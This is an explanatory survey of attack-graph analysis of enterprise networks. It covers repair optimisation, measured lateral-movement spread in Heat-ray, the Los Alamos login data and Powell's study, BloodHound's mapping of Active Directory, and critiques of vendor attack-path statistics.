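An administrator with an attack graph usually wants to find the fewest changes that will keep intruders from the target. In the backup example, removing either permission is enough. Larger networks allow many attacks, and one repair may block several of them, so the administrator must find the smallest set of repairs that blocks every attack. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* shows that this is equivalent to a standard problem called *minimum hitting set*. The defender treats each attack as the set of steps it needs and chooses the fewest steps that include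 at least one from every set.

Finding the fewest repairs that block an attacker is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 30 possible repairs give more than a billion. The problem is hard because patching one program removes every edge that depends on its flaw, wherever those edges are in the graph. If each repair removed only one edge from an ordinary graph, standard algorithms would quickly find the fewest cuts.

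A practical alternative is a *greedy* method, which repeatedly picks the repair that blocks the most remaining attacks. It often works well but can miss the best answer. Suppose there are six attacks, and three possible repairs:

- Repair X blocks attacks 1, 2 and 3.
- Repair Y blocks attacks 4, 5 and 6.
- Repair Z blocks attacks 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Repairs X and Y together block every attack. The greedy method starts with Z because Z blocks four attacks, but it then needs both X and Y to block attacks 1 and 6, so it makes three repairs instead of two. In general, the greedy method can make more repairs than necessary, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of attacks. Phillips and Swiler noted that guaranteeing anything better than a logarithmic factor is NP-hard, though they thought real attack graphs might have special structure that makes the problem easier.

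Defenders can also settle for a *minimal* set of repairs, one from which no repair can be dropped without reopening an attack, even if a smaller set exists. Sheyner and colleagues gave a fast procedure that removes attack steps one at a time until the intruder can no longer reach the target. As published, the resulting set may include steps that did not need to be removed. A second pass fixes this by restoring each step in turn and removing it again only if the target becomes reachable. Both passes are fast relative to the size of the attack graph, but they can still be slow on a graph with 10 million edges. In their small example, the intruder needed three specific types of attack out of four, so blocking any one of those three was enough.

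### Putting probabilities on steps

So far every step has been either possible or impossible. Phillips and Swiler also wanted each edge to have a number, such as the chance that the step succeeds, the time it takes or its cost to the attacker. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing a path is the product of the chances of its steps, so two steps with chances of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.2. Standard route-finding algorithms add lengths, so the analyst replaces each chance *p* with −log *p*. The shortest path is then the one most likely to succeed. Phillips and Swiler suggested taking the numbers from experts, attack records and experiments, and advised looking at all the near-best paths because the numbers would only be rough.

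Sheyner and colleagues used probabilities to compare defences. They acknowledged choosing these arbitrarily, such as an 80% chance of detecting one type of attack. An intruder who always made the best choice had a 0.2 chance of reaching the target unnoticed. Monitoring traffic between the two target machines reduced this to 0.025, while putting a detector on the second machine reduced it only to 0.16. The 0.2 figure does not estimate any real intruder's chances, but the comparison is useful if the detection rates are roughly right.

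The steps are also often not independent, a problem that better numbers would not solve. Suppose two routes to a server both depend on the same stolen password, which has a 50% chance of still working. Treating the routes as independent gives a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, and ten such routes would give 99.9%. The true figure is 50% in both cases, because all the routes fail together if the password has changed.

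When an attack step requires several conditions together, assuming they are independent can underestimate the intruder's chance of success. If an intruder has a 10% chance of getting permission to copy backups and a 10% chance of getting permission to read the key, independence implies a 1% chance of getting both. But if both permissions belong to the same support account, an intruder who takes over that account gets both, so the chance is 10%. Phillips and Swiler wrote in 1998 that gaining access to two users' accounts is "highly correlated" and suggested treating it as a single event.

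### Weighting connections by privilege

*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) leaves out software flaws. Tyagi and Murugesan work for ColorTokens, which sells tools for dividing networks into segments. They reason that an intruder with a valid account can log on to another machine without exploiting any flaw, so they weight each connection by how easily it lets an intruder move further through the network. A service for operating a machine remotely might get 0.9, because whoever uses it can start working from that machine immediately. A database connection might get only 0.2.

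The method multiplies weights along a path and treats alternative routes as independent, so two routes with chances *p* and *q* have a combined chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). It also assumes the first hop always succeeds, so weights affect only later hops.

In the simplest example, a web server connects to an application server, which connects back to the web server and on to a database. The last connection has a weight of 0.3. An intruder who starts at the web server is certain to reach the application server and has a 0.3 chance of reaching the database in two hops. Averaged over all three starting points, the expected loss is 70% of the network, counting the machine where the intruder starts. The weights have little effect on that figure, because eight of the nine probabilities in the average are 0 or 1 whatever the weights are.

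Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge that routes are not independent when they all rely on one stolen credential. For such cases they offer a lower bound that counts only the most likely of the routes through different intermediate machines. But their formula also overstates the risk when there is only one route. If the intruder in the example may take three hops instead of two, the calculated chance of reaching the database rises from 0.3 to 0.51, although no new route exists. This happens because the formula counts the same final step again as an independent attempt, and with enough hops the result approaches certainty. The scores are therefore safest for comparing two designs of the same network with the same small limit on hops.

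The method is easy to apply because it needs only a list of connections and a rough weight for each type of service. But it weights each connection separately, so it can't record joint conditions, such as the fact that the backup and its key are of little use alone but together give access to the payroll.

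## Measured spread in two large organisations

Most early attack graphs covered small or simulated networks, so they could not show how far an intruder would get inside a very large organisation. In *Heat-ray* (2009), Dunagan, Zheng and Simon measured this in an organisation with almost 200,000 machines. They ignored software flaws and looked only at who logs on where and who has administrator rights over what. They also coined the term "identity snowball".

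### What the graph contained

The organisation used Kerberos, a common system for proving identity with tickets. When Alice logs on to her computer, it receives a broad ticket that lets it request access to anything on her behalf. When she opens a file on Bob's machine, her computer sends Bob's a narrow ticket that works only there. An intruder on Bob's machine gets only the narrow ticket, while an intruder on Alice's computer can act as Alice wherever she has rights. Logging on to a machine therefore exposes an account much more than contacting it from another computer.

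Heat-ray, the researchers' system, used four types of edge:

| Edge | Why control passes along it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Machine → account | The account logged on to the machine | 130,796 |
| Account → group | The account is a member of the group | 3,695,878 |
| Account → machine | The account has administrator rights on the machine | 309,182 |
| Group → machine | The group's members have administrator rights on the machine | 380,320 |

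The data covered 8.5 days in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 groups and about 4.5 million edges. Logins made up less than 3% of the edges, but they are the only edges that lead out of a machine, so a snowball attack needs one each time it leaves a machine.

All four types of edge were very unevenly distributed. For example, about 30,000 accounts each logged on to only one machine, while a few logged on to a very large number.

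### How far one foothold led

Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 machines at random from those where at least one account had logged on, and computed how many other machines a snowball attack could take over from each. The number was more than 1,000 for 981 of the 1,000 machines. The researchers withheld exact numbers above 1,000 for confidentiality, so the true figures may have been far larger.

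The sample left out machines with no recorded logins. There must have been at least 66,835 of these, a third of the total, because the graph has only 130,796 login edges. No snowball could start from them during that period. The 98% figure therefore describes machines in active use.

The calculation also ignored when each login happened, in effect assuming that people keep logging on to the same machines, so a patient intruder will eventually see every login again. The researchers therefore tested 100 starting machines under the opposite assumption, that no login was ever repeated. They followed the logins in the order they happened and assumed that tickets vanished immediately after use. In the median case, the intruder could still take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

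Even this test measures only how fast the configuration would have let a snowball attack spread if the intruder took every opportunity immediately and nobody noticed. In 2009 the researchers did not know of any such attack inside a large company, although intruders had used similar methods across several other institutions.

### Choosing what to remove

Earlier tools generally looked for routes to a few valuable machines. Dunagan and colleagues considered this inadequate for a large organisation, where losing thousands of ordinary desktop computers would also be unacceptable. They needed a way to limit spread without naming a target.

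They used a method called *sparsest cut*, which looks for a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into large separate parts. More exactly, it tries to minimise this ratio:

total cost of the removed edges ÷ number of pairs of machines they separate

Suppose a network has 100 machines and all edges are equally hard to remove. Removing one edge might protect a single machine from the other 99, which separates 99 pairs. Removing two other edges might stop one half of the network from reaching the other half, which separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, or 1,250 per edge. Sparsest cut therefore selects the two edges.

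Finding the best cut exactly is NP-hard, like finding the fewest repairs, so Heat-ray estimates it. Each round works as follows:

1. The program samples nodes, traces shortest paths to and from them, and counts how many of these paths cross each edge. This count is the edge's *benefit*, meaning how much its removal would help.
2. It compares each edge's benefit with its estimated cost and proposes 900 changes. Of these, 300 are single edges and 600 are groups of edges that share a start or an end, such as all of one group's administrator rights.
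3. An administrator accepts some proposals and rejects others.
4. The program uses these answers to estimate the cost of every edge again.

An edge's cost reflects how much changing it would disrupt people's work. An edge may be a choke point because many people need it. Nobody can label millions of edges by hand, so Heat-ray estimates costs from the administrator's decisions. It treats an accepted change as evidence that the edge's cost is below its benefit, and a rejected one as evidence that the cost is higher. A support vector machine, a machine-learning method, then fits a formula that estimates cost from 12 simple counts, such as the number of accounts leading into the edge's starting node. The formula applies to every edge, including those the administrator has never seen.

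Over ten rounds the program made 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were acceptable. The share of starting machines that could reach over 1,000 others fell from 981 in 1,000 to 453 after one round and 41 after ten, a 96% reduction. The process took less than three hours, most of it spent reading proposals.

Only 78 changes produced the first big drop. Nine of them took administrator rights away from large groups, some with thousands of members. The other 69 concerned automated scripts that used a powerful account to log on to many machines. Such a script exposes the account's credentials on every machine it logs on to, so an attacker who controls one of those machines can reach all the others. The researchers' remedy was to have the script use a temporary account on each machine. From the third round onwards, most changes restricted where powerful administrators could log on, for example to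 their own desktops or laptops.

The researchers judged the proposals themselves, using guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators. Someone who had to deal with complaints from colleagues might have rejected more of the proposals. The researchers also calculated the 41 by deleting edges from the graph, although administrators did make some of the changes.

The machine learning helped less than the graph search. When the researchers switched it off, the number of dangerous starting machines was only 2.6% higher on average over the first two rounds. Over the next six it was 21.4% higher, because the remaining useful changes were harder to find.

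In *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, Ngo (2026) points out that most later methods assume the administrator's decision about every edge is known in advance. Ngo instead proposes showing administrators a complete attack path and asking which of its edges they can remove, so that each answer breaks at least one path.

### Judging each grant on its own

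Dunagan and colleagues also tested simple rules that an organisation might follow without analysing the whole graph. One was to take administrator rights away from the 3,000 groups with the most members. This achieved little, because only 2.4% of those groups had such rights anywhere. They then ranked groups by the number of members multiplied by the number of machines the group could administer. They ranked accounts by the number of machines the account logged on to multiplied by the number it could administer.

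| Method | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that could still reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Limit the highest-ranked accounts to one machine each | 776 |
| Remove the highest-ranked groups' administrator rights | 503 |
| Both rules together | 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The group rule removed the rights of 167 groups, slightly more than the 160 that Heat-ray found, but still left half of the starting machines dangerous. Heat-ray changed both group rights and logins, so the fairest comparison is with the two rules together, which left almost six times as many dangerous machines as Heat-ray did.

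These rules score each grant by its size, which can be misleading. For example, a group of 50 people with rights on 50 machines scores 2,500, but if those people and machines can already reach one another in other ways, removing the group's rights changes nothing. A group of two people with rights on one machine scores 2, but if that machine is the only route from one department of 5,000 machines to another of the same size, removing the grant separates 25 million pairs of machines.

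Reviewing grants one at a time still has some value, since the two rules eliminated about three-quarters of the dangerous starting machines. The rules catch grants that are obviously too large but miss small ones in important places. Someone reviewing a small grant to an AI agent would have the same difficulty. Dunagan and colleagues blamed the organisation's exposure on many decisions that each seemed reasonable locally, because people made them without tools to show their combined effect.

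### The threshold

A few changes can have a large effect partly because spread has a threshold. Suppose that each machine an intruder controls yields *k* new ones on average. The foothold yields *k* machines, those yield *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the expected total, including the foothold, is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

This gives 2 machines when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Once *k* passes 1, each generation is larger than the one before until the intruder starts to run out of new machines, so the intruder can take over a large share of the network.

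If the links between machines are random, that share *s* satisfies the equation *s* = 1 − e^(−*ks*). *s* is also the chance that a spread takes off instead of dying out after a few machines.

| *k* | Result in a large random network |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 machines on average |
| 0.9 | 10 machines on average |
| 1.1 | 18% chance of losing about 18% of the network |
| 1.5 | 58% chance of losing about 58% |
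| 2 | 80% chance of losing about 80% |

In a network of 100,000 machines, raising *k* from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the expected loss from 10 machines to about 3,100. Increasing the number of links by less than a quarter therefore makes the expected loss about 300 times as large. Conversely, defenders can prevent most large spreads by bringing *k* below 1, even if some paths remain.

### Login records from Los Alamos

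In *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* (2014), Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues looked for this threshold in login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The records cover nine months and 708 million successful logins by 11,362 users on 22,284 computers. The laboratory replaced the names with codes and released the records as *Anonymized User-Computer Authentication Associations in Time* (2014).

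Their graph links a user to a computer if the user's credential has been used there. Computers often keep, or *cache*, such credentials. Suppose one user logs on to computers 1 and 2, and another logs on to computers 2 and 3. An intruder on computer 1 can use the first user's credential to enter computer 2, find the second user's credential there and continue to computer 3, which the first user may never have logged on to. If the two users did not share computer 2, they and their machines would form separate groups in the graph.

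A *connected component* is a set of users and computers joined by a chain of such links. In this model, an intruder who controls any computer in a component can eventually reach all the others, so Hagberg and colleagues measured risk by the size of the largest component. They focused on ten-hour working days, when the graph is densest. On one such day, 8,272 users logged on to 9,857 computers. About nine in ten computers had only one user and so could not link groups, but a few had over 1,000 users.

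The researchers then replayed the logins with a limit, *d*, on how many credentials each computer could hold at once. When a new user logged on to a full computer, the computer dropped its oldest credential. For comparison, they used a random model with *n* computers and *m* users, in which every computer holds exactly *d* credentials.

The threshold for this model follows from counting new machines. An intruder who enters a computer with one credential finds *d* − 1 others. Each credential is on about *dn*/*m* other computers, so:

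*k* = *d*(*d* − 1)*n*/*m*

The researchers set *m* to 10,000, roughly the number of users, and *n* to 1,000, roughly the number of computers with more than one user. This gives *k* = 0.6 for a limit of three credentials, 1.2 for four and 2.0 for five, so the largest component should grow suddenly at a limit of about four.

Limiting only the number of credentials per computer produced no such jump in the real data. The largest component shrank steadily as the limit fell, and getting it below a tenth of its original size required a limit of two credentials per computer, which the researchers thought impractical. This was because a few accounts, often automated ones for jobs such as backups and monitoring, log on to a very large number of computers. Even if a computer holds only three credentials, one belonging to the backup account links it to every other computer holding that credential.

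The jump appeared when the researchers also limited how many computers each user could be logged on to at once. The largest component had 26 computers and 34 users when both limits were three, and 1,476 computers and 962 users when both were five. Hagberg and colleagues acknowledged that a limit on users might be hard to enforce. They also assumed that people would keep the same habits, although a limit would probably force them to log on more often.

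The Los Alamos graph exaggerates an intruder's reach by assuming that anyone who can log on to a shared server can take every other user's credentials from it. Doing so usually requires administrator rights, which Heat-ray's graph included. The Los Alamos components are therefore better for comparing restrictions than for predicting how many machines an intruder would take over.

### Machines that look ordinary alone

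Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, studied a smaller Windows network of 3,791 machines and counted a link only if a credential on one machine gave administrator rights on another. He treated an intrusion as a contagion. A machine is infected if the intruder controls it, and it can then infect any machine it links to. In the basic model, every attempt to steal a credential succeeds, nobody detects the intruder and infected machines never recover, so the infection eventually spreads to every machine that can be reached from the first one by following links.

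Powell's first graph included only local accounts, whose credentials stay on a machine permanently. His second added seven days of login sessions, which temporarily leave behind the credentials of administrators who have much wider rights. He merged nearly identical machines in both graphs.

| | Local accounts only | With login sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Machines after merging | 3,389 | 3,601 |
| Links | 8,747 | 547,334 |
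| Average number of direct links from a machine | 2.6 | 152 |
| Average number of machines reached | 2.9 | 373 |

Following chains of links adds only 0.3 machines to the average, although the simple formula would put this network, with 2.6 links per machine, well above the threshold, and the intruder should gain control of most of it. More than 40% of the links led to the same two machines, and most chains ended after a step or less. A link counts towards *k* only if it leads to a machine the intruder doesn't yet control, and it helps the spread continue only if that machine links to others.

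Login sessions increased the average reach more than 100-fold, to 152 machines, but this was still about a tenth of the network. Only 362 machines held administrators' session credentials. An attacker could reach more than 1,000 other machines from many of these, but almost none from most machines in the network, so the average is not typical of either group.

The arrangement of links can matter more than their number. Take two invented networks, each with 1,000 machines and about 1,000 links:

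- In network A, 500 machines have a link to one management server, and that server has links to the other 499. Half of the machines can therefore reach 500 others.
- In network B, 500 machines have a link to one server that leads nowhere, and a different server has links to about 500 machines. Nearly every machine can reach at most one other.

The average number of direct links is about one in both networks, but the average reach is about 250 machines in A and about one in B. Spread is most dangerous when the machines that are easiest to reach also give access to many others.

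Powell looked for *spreaders*, machines that give unusually wide access either directly or through a chain. He compared five measures, including how many machines each one could reach and how often it lay on paths between others, and found 56 spreaders among the 3,389 machines. Two of them could each reach 80 others, one mostly through 73 direct links and the other through 26 direct links and chains of up to five steps. The second machine's own access was not especially alarming, and the danger came from the accounts further along the chain.

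The same defence also affected the two machines differently. Powell modelled a rule that stopped local accounts from logging on remotely. The machine with long chains could then reach only 3 others instead of 80, while the one with many direct links could still reach 67. The rule did not remove rights granted through groups, so it worked well only where chains depended on rights granted directly to accounts.

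Another danger came from *escalators*, machines where an intruder can take over an administrator's session and use it to enter a machine where a more powerful administrator is logged on. One escalator had links to only 22 machines, but one of those held a session that gave access to 2,450. Of the 362 machines with administrators' sessions, 348 were escalators.

However, only 35 of about 2,000 local administrator accounts could reach any of the sessions. Powell also estimated a 4% chance that an intruder who took over a random workstation through a fraudulent email would be one step from a domain administrator's session, since 78 of 1,877 workstations were in that position.

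A Windows feature that avoids leaving credentials on remote machines reduced the number of escalators one step from a domain administrator, from 149 to 94. The 4% estimate did not change, because the feature mainly helped servers and the emails would hit workstations. Counting removed paths can therefore overstate safety if those paths start where intruders rarely do.

Powell also tried a version in which defenders had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder at each new machine. The chance of completing five steps unnoticed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so long chains matter less than short ones. He used this version to find *gatekeepers*, machines that many routes to an important target pass through. In one example, allowing for detection reduced the gatekeepers from five to two, which would leave a small security team fewer machines to watch.

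Powell stressed that his numbers describe only one network, but they show that the average number of links is a poor guide to where a network stands relative to the threshold.

### Newer measurements

The Heat-ray data is nearly 20 years old, and Los Alamos released its login records in 2014. Windows now protects credentials better, so neither set of numbers is a reliable estimate for a typical organisation today. The underlying problem remains, though. Ngo describes how directories drift from safe settings as administrators grant extra rights, forget old ones or log on to less protected machines, and cites a 2025 survey in which about 70% of users had a path to Tier 0.

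Freitas, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *D2M*, compared three networks by simulating intruders who moved from machine to machine and tried to reach the domain controller. The results varied enormously:

| Network | Machines | Average connections per machine | Chance of reaching the domain controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, small | 100 | 5.6 | 52.5% |
| Microsoft, large | 2,039 | 3.8 | 0.5% |
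| Los Alamos | 14,813 | 30.2 | 97.6% |

The strictest limits on administrators' credentials reduced the intruder's chance of success to zero in the small Microsoft network, but made no useful difference in the densely connected Los Alamos network. However, Freitas and colleagues didn't know where the real credentials were, so they placed them at random. They also assumed that the domain controller was the machine with the highest score on a standard measure of network importance. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the pattern of connections matters than of how much risk any of these organisations faced.

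Organisations have good reason to keep such data secret. Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail because the graph effectively showed how to break into it. *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024) used artificial directory graphs because real ones are sensitive. Real data is also scarce in research on detecting lateral movement. According to Larroche's *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (2026), the two most popular datasets are another Los Alamos collection, released in 2015, and a 2020 collection from a simulated network.

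Companies that sell security products can observe many more networks. Zero Networks' *One Compromised System and BOOM, Meet Your Blast Radius* (2026) covers 400 corporate networks over the year to December 2025. In the median case, one compromised machine could reach 85% of internal systems in one step and nearly all of them in two. The company's later report, *80% of Enterprise Servers Are Wide Open Once Attackers Get Inside* (2026), covers 312 networks and reports that 80% of servers were reachable from anywhere inside the network.

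Both reports are recent and cover far more organisations than the academic studies, but Zero Networks sells tools for closing these connections. The figures measure whether one machine can contact another, not whether an intruder would have a credential that works there. Tyagi and Murugesan point out that counting every connection equally can overstate the risk.

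## BloodHound and the mapping of Active Directory

BloodHound is a free program that collects data from a company's Active Directory and finds the chains of access that lead to its most powerful accounts. Administrators and intruders have been able to use it since 2016. Before then, Dunagan and colleagues had to write their own software to draw one organisation's attack graph.

### From control paths to BloodHound

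*Chemins de contrôle en environnement Active Directory* (Bouillot and Gras, 2014) was a forerunner of BloodHound. Bouillot and Gras, who worked in the audit office of ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, asked who the administrator of a domain is. The member list of Domain Admins gives only part of the answer, because anyone who can gain control of a member is in effect an administrator too.

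Security audits at the time focused on the state of accounts and on directory permissions. Bouillot and Gras added other links, such as which accounts log on to which machines, because the longer paths appear only when all the links are in one graph. They also found that even in a newly installed domain, members of the Print Operators group can load software into the core of a domain controller's operating system, which gives the group more power than its name suggests.

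Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder came to the idea as penetration testers, whose clients paid them to break into networks and report how they did it. They usually worked through an identity snowball by hand and could see the whole route only after reaching their goal. That route might not have been the shortest. In *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, Robbins and Vazarkar (2016) proposed using graph theory to find the routes in advance. They called the chaining of administrator rights "derivative admin".

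The three released BloodHound at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2016. Robbins says in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that it finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks by hand. The security company SpecterOps now develops BloodHound and sells defenders a version called BloodHound Enterprise. The SpecterOps paper *An ACE Up the Sleeve* credits the French work as one of the first projects to cover these control relationships.

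### What the edges mean

Robbins describes the data as answers to four questions: who is logged in where, who can administer what, who is in which groups, and who has control over which objects. The directory holds most of the data on groups and objects, and ordinary users can read most of the directory. Data on logins and local administrators is harder to collect because, as Bouillot and Gras explain, a program has to query every machine separately.

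These are the main kinds of edge:

| Edge | What it means |
|---|---|
| Account → group | The account is a member, so it has all the group's rights |
| Account or group → machine | It has administrator rights on the machine |
| Machine → account | The account has a session there, so the machine holds its credentials |
| Account or group → another account | It may reset that account's password |
| Account or group → another group | It may change who belongs to that group |
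| Account or group → another account | It may obtain a certificate in that account's name |

A certificate is a signed file that proves an identity, much as a passport does, and many companies run their own servers to issue them. Someone who can obtain a certificate in another person's name has a credential for that person. The right to issue certificates can therefore give someone as much power as control of the accounts named in them.

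Some kinds of control, such as copying everyone's password hashes from a domain controller, require an identity to hold two permissions at once. According to SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025), BloodHound records each permission as an edge that paths cannot use, then adds a usable edge only if one identity holds both. An ordinary graph can therefore represent a joint condition, such as needing both the backup and its key.

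### Five ordinary grants

SpecterOps gives three examples of links that look harmless alone: a helpdesk worker who can reset passwords, an old group with access to a file server, and an administrator's session left open on a shared machine. An invented company could have all three in one path:

| Step | Edge | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya → Helpdesk group | Priya answers calls from staff |
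| 2 | Helpdesk group → Tom's account | Staff forget their passwords, so the helpdesk may reset them |
| 3 | Tom's account → File Support group | Tom organised an office move and had to add contractors to the group |
| 4 | File Support group → file server | The contractors had to install software on the server |
| 5 | File server → Dana's account | Dana, a domain administrator, logged on to fix an urgent fault and left her session open |

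Priya can therefore gain control of the whole domain, although nobody meant to give her more than helpdesk access. Someone reviewing the two accounts separately would see nothing wrong, because Priya's has one group membership and Dana is supposed to be a domain administrator.

The five edges also differ in how easily the company can remove them. The helpdesk needs step 2 every day. Step 3 has had no purpose since the office move, so removing it would disrupt almost nothing and would cut the path just as well as removing step 2. Step 5 disappears when Dana logs off, but returns the next time she works on the server in the same way.

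### Finding the shortest path

The program can find Priya's path by working backwards from Tier 0 and numbering the nodes. Tier 0 accounts and machines get 0, every other node with an edge into one of them gets 1, every unnumbered node with an edge into a node numbered 1 gets 2, and so on.

In the example, Dana's account gets 0, the file server 1, the File Support group 2, Tom's account 3, the Helpdesk group 4 and Priya's account 5. Each number is the length of the shortest path from that node to Tier 0. To find a shortest path, the program starts at Priya's account and repeatedly follows an edge to a node whose number is one lower. A node without a number has no path to Tier 0 in the graph.

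This search examines each edge at most once. Bouillot and Gras adopted a version of it after trying a simpler approach, which was to query their database for every path up to a certain length. The queries stopped finishing when that length reached about five, and real paths were often longer. One of the domains they studied had tens of thousands of nodes and several million edges. Their first diagrams were unreadable because the most powerful groups had links to almost everything, so they started by drawing only the shortest paths.

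The shortest path may not be the easiest one for an intruder, because the search counts every edge as one step, whether it represents a permanent group membership or a session that lasted ten minutes.

### Tiered administration

Microsoft's tier model is meant to prevent paths like Priya's. Below Tier 0, it places the company's servers in Tier 1 and ordinary users and their computers in Tier 2. *ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024) describes the two main ways organisations break the model. Someone from a more powerful tier logs on to a less protected machine, or someone in a lower tier receives rights over a machine in a higher one. Under the model, Dana would have had a separate account for working on servers, and the file server would never have held her domain administrator credentials.

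In the tier model, if no edge leads from a lower tier to a higher one, no path does either, because any such path would have to include an edge that crosses upward. An administrator can therefore check edges one at a time and ignore how they combine, which would not be safe in an ordinary directory.

However, this works only if every account and machine is in the right tier. Davis (2025), in *Getting Started with BHE*, warns that BloodHound Enterprise shows attack paths accurately only if the customer has defined Tier 0 correctly. Customers often haven't. *ADillesHeel*, a 2024 TROOPERS conference talk, reports that the speakers' customers had on average 580% more Tier 0 accounts than they knew about. At that rate, a company that believed it had 10 would have 68. An administrator who judged groups by their names would probably leave Print Operators out of Tier 0.

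Organisations have also found the model hard to put into practice. Microsoft introduced it in 2014 and later added a stricter design that kept administrators' accounts in a separate directory. SpecterOps reports that organisations spent years and millions of dollars putting these designs in place, and that only a couple of the stricter environments are still in active use. It blames the lack of a way to check whether the boundaries held. SpecterOps sells a product that checks them, but its explanation is plausible, since nobody can find an upward edge among millions by reading lists.

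### Beyond one directory

In 2016 BloodHound had three kinds of node and a few kinds of edge, all within Active Directory. By 2025 it had over 30 kinds of node and more than 130 kinds of edge.

SpecterOps first added Microsoft's cloud directory, now called Entra ID, to BloodHound as a separate graph with no links to a company's own network. But many companies synchronise the two directories, so that a person's office password also works in the cloud, or the reverse. SpecterOps later added edges for these links and found many existing paths to Domain Admins in some networks where none had been known. Some paths went from the office network to the cloud and back.

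Crandell (2025), in *Taming the Attack Graph*, suggests treating each platform as a separate graph with its own Tier 0, then mapping the links between platforms. Domain Admins are Tier 0 in Active Directory, as are Global Administrators in Entra ID and organisation administrators on the code-hosting service GitHub. Whoever controls a platform's Tier 0 controls everything on it, so an analyst can simplify the graph by reducing the platform to one node.

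Crandell also describes "credential watering holes", places that hold credentials for many systems, such as password vaults and shared folders containing configuration files. GitHub has a service that searches code for passwords and keys that programmers left there by mistake. The service helps organisations remove them, but it also collects them in one list, and someone who can read that list may gain access to several other platforms.

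Techzine (2026) reported in February that BloodHound Enterprise had added support for GitHub, for the login service Okta, and for Apple computers managed with Jamf. AI agents need identities too, so they add more nodes and edges to the map.

### Why the number of paths misleads

Vendors often describe the danger by counting attack paths. Help Net Security's *Why CISOs should rethink identity risk through attack paths*, which summarises the SpecterOps report, gives a typical figure of over 22 million potential paths for an organisation with 10,000 identities. *ADillesHeel* estimates that one customer had about 4,221 trillion.

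These numbers are so large because the choices at each junction multiply. Suppose Priya's company has 2,000 employees, 40 of whom are in the Helpdesk group. Each of the 40 has one path to Dana's account. The number of paths then grows as the company changes:

| Change | Paths from helpdesk staff to a domain administrator |
|---|---|
| Original company | 40 |
| Two of Tom's colleagues can also edit the File Support group | 120 |
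| The group also administers a second server | 240 |
| Two domain administrators, not one, have sessions on each server | 480 |

The count has grown twelvefold, but almost the same people could become a starting point for an attack. They are the helpdesk staff, Tom and his two colleagues, who make up about 2% of employees.

Counting paths can also overstate how much a repair helps. If the company stops one of Tom's colleagues from editing the group, the number of paths falls by a third, from 480 to 320. That colleague no longer has a path, but all 40 helpdesk workers still do.

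SpecterOps illustrates the growth in the number of paths with cities that all have roads to one another. Three cities give 6 routes that visit every city once, five give 120, and ten give 3,628,800. Including shorter routes raises the total for three cities to 12.

The company's most prominent claim about repairs has the same weakness. SpecterOps (2026) advertises that fixing one choke point removes up to 17,000 attack paths on average. In a network with 22 million paths, that would be less than 0.1 per cent. The fix might protect thousands of people or nobody, depending on whether other routes remained.

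A better measure is the share of identities with at least one path to Tier 0. It doesn't rise when an identity that already has a path gains another, and it falls only when an identity loses its last path. BloodHound Enterprise reports exposure as a percentage, according to Risky Business' *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise*, although SpecterOps also recommends tracking the total number of paths.

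The share has limits too. It counts a one-step path the same as a ten-step path, and an account that receives fraudulent emails every day the same as one that nobody uses. It also depends on which accounts the organisation has put in Tier 0.

### How common the paths are

The best-known figure comes from a vendor, SpecterOps (2025), which states that on average over 70% of users in an Active Directory domain have at least one path to Tier 0. Cyber Defense Magazine repeats the figure and adds that misconfigured certificate services create openings for over half of users. The article attributes many paths to privileges granted for practical reasons.

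SpecterOps has a commercial interest in a high number, and organisations that buy a tool for finding attack paths may have more of these paths than others do. An average of 70% could also mean that seven organisations in ten are completely exposed and the other three are nearly safe, because a single bad edge from a group that contains everyone gives all users a path at once. SpecterOps has found networks where every ordinary user was an administrator on every workstation.

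Nguyen and colleagues checked ADSynth, a program that generates artificial directories for research, against a real university directory with about 100,000 nodes, 1.2 million edges and 30,000 users. In the artificial directory that most closely resembled the university's, only 0.02% of ordinary users had a path to Domain Admins, which would be about six of 30,000 users.

The two figures measure slightly different things. Domain Admins is only one part of Tier 0, and ADSynth's graphs leave out some edges that BloodHound now includes, such as those for certificates. One university is also too small a sample to show what is typical. But the gap is so wide that no organisation should assume the vendor's average applies to it without measuring.

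### Testing the promise of choke points

Researchers can also use ADSynth to test whether a few repairs cut most attack paths. It first creates departments, users and machines in tiers, then adds permissions and sessions that obey the tier rules. Finally, it adds random mistakes, such as a highly privileged user logging on to an ordinary computer. Two settings control the number of mistakes, so researchers can compare a well-run directory with a badly run one.

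Nguyen and colleagues measured what share of the shortest paths from ordinary users to Domain Admins passed through each node. In the tidy directory, some nodes each lay on more than 80% of these paths, and the university's directory had a similar pattern. The badly run directory had no significant choke points, because its many mistakes created many separate routes.

They then ran GoodHound, an open-source tool that ranks the weakest links. Removing 29 links eliminated all the shortest attack paths in the tidy directory, and the university's directory gave a similar result. A directory of the same size from an older generator, which assigned permissions at random, required about 600 removals. The older generator's data therefore made the task look much harder than it was in a well-run network.

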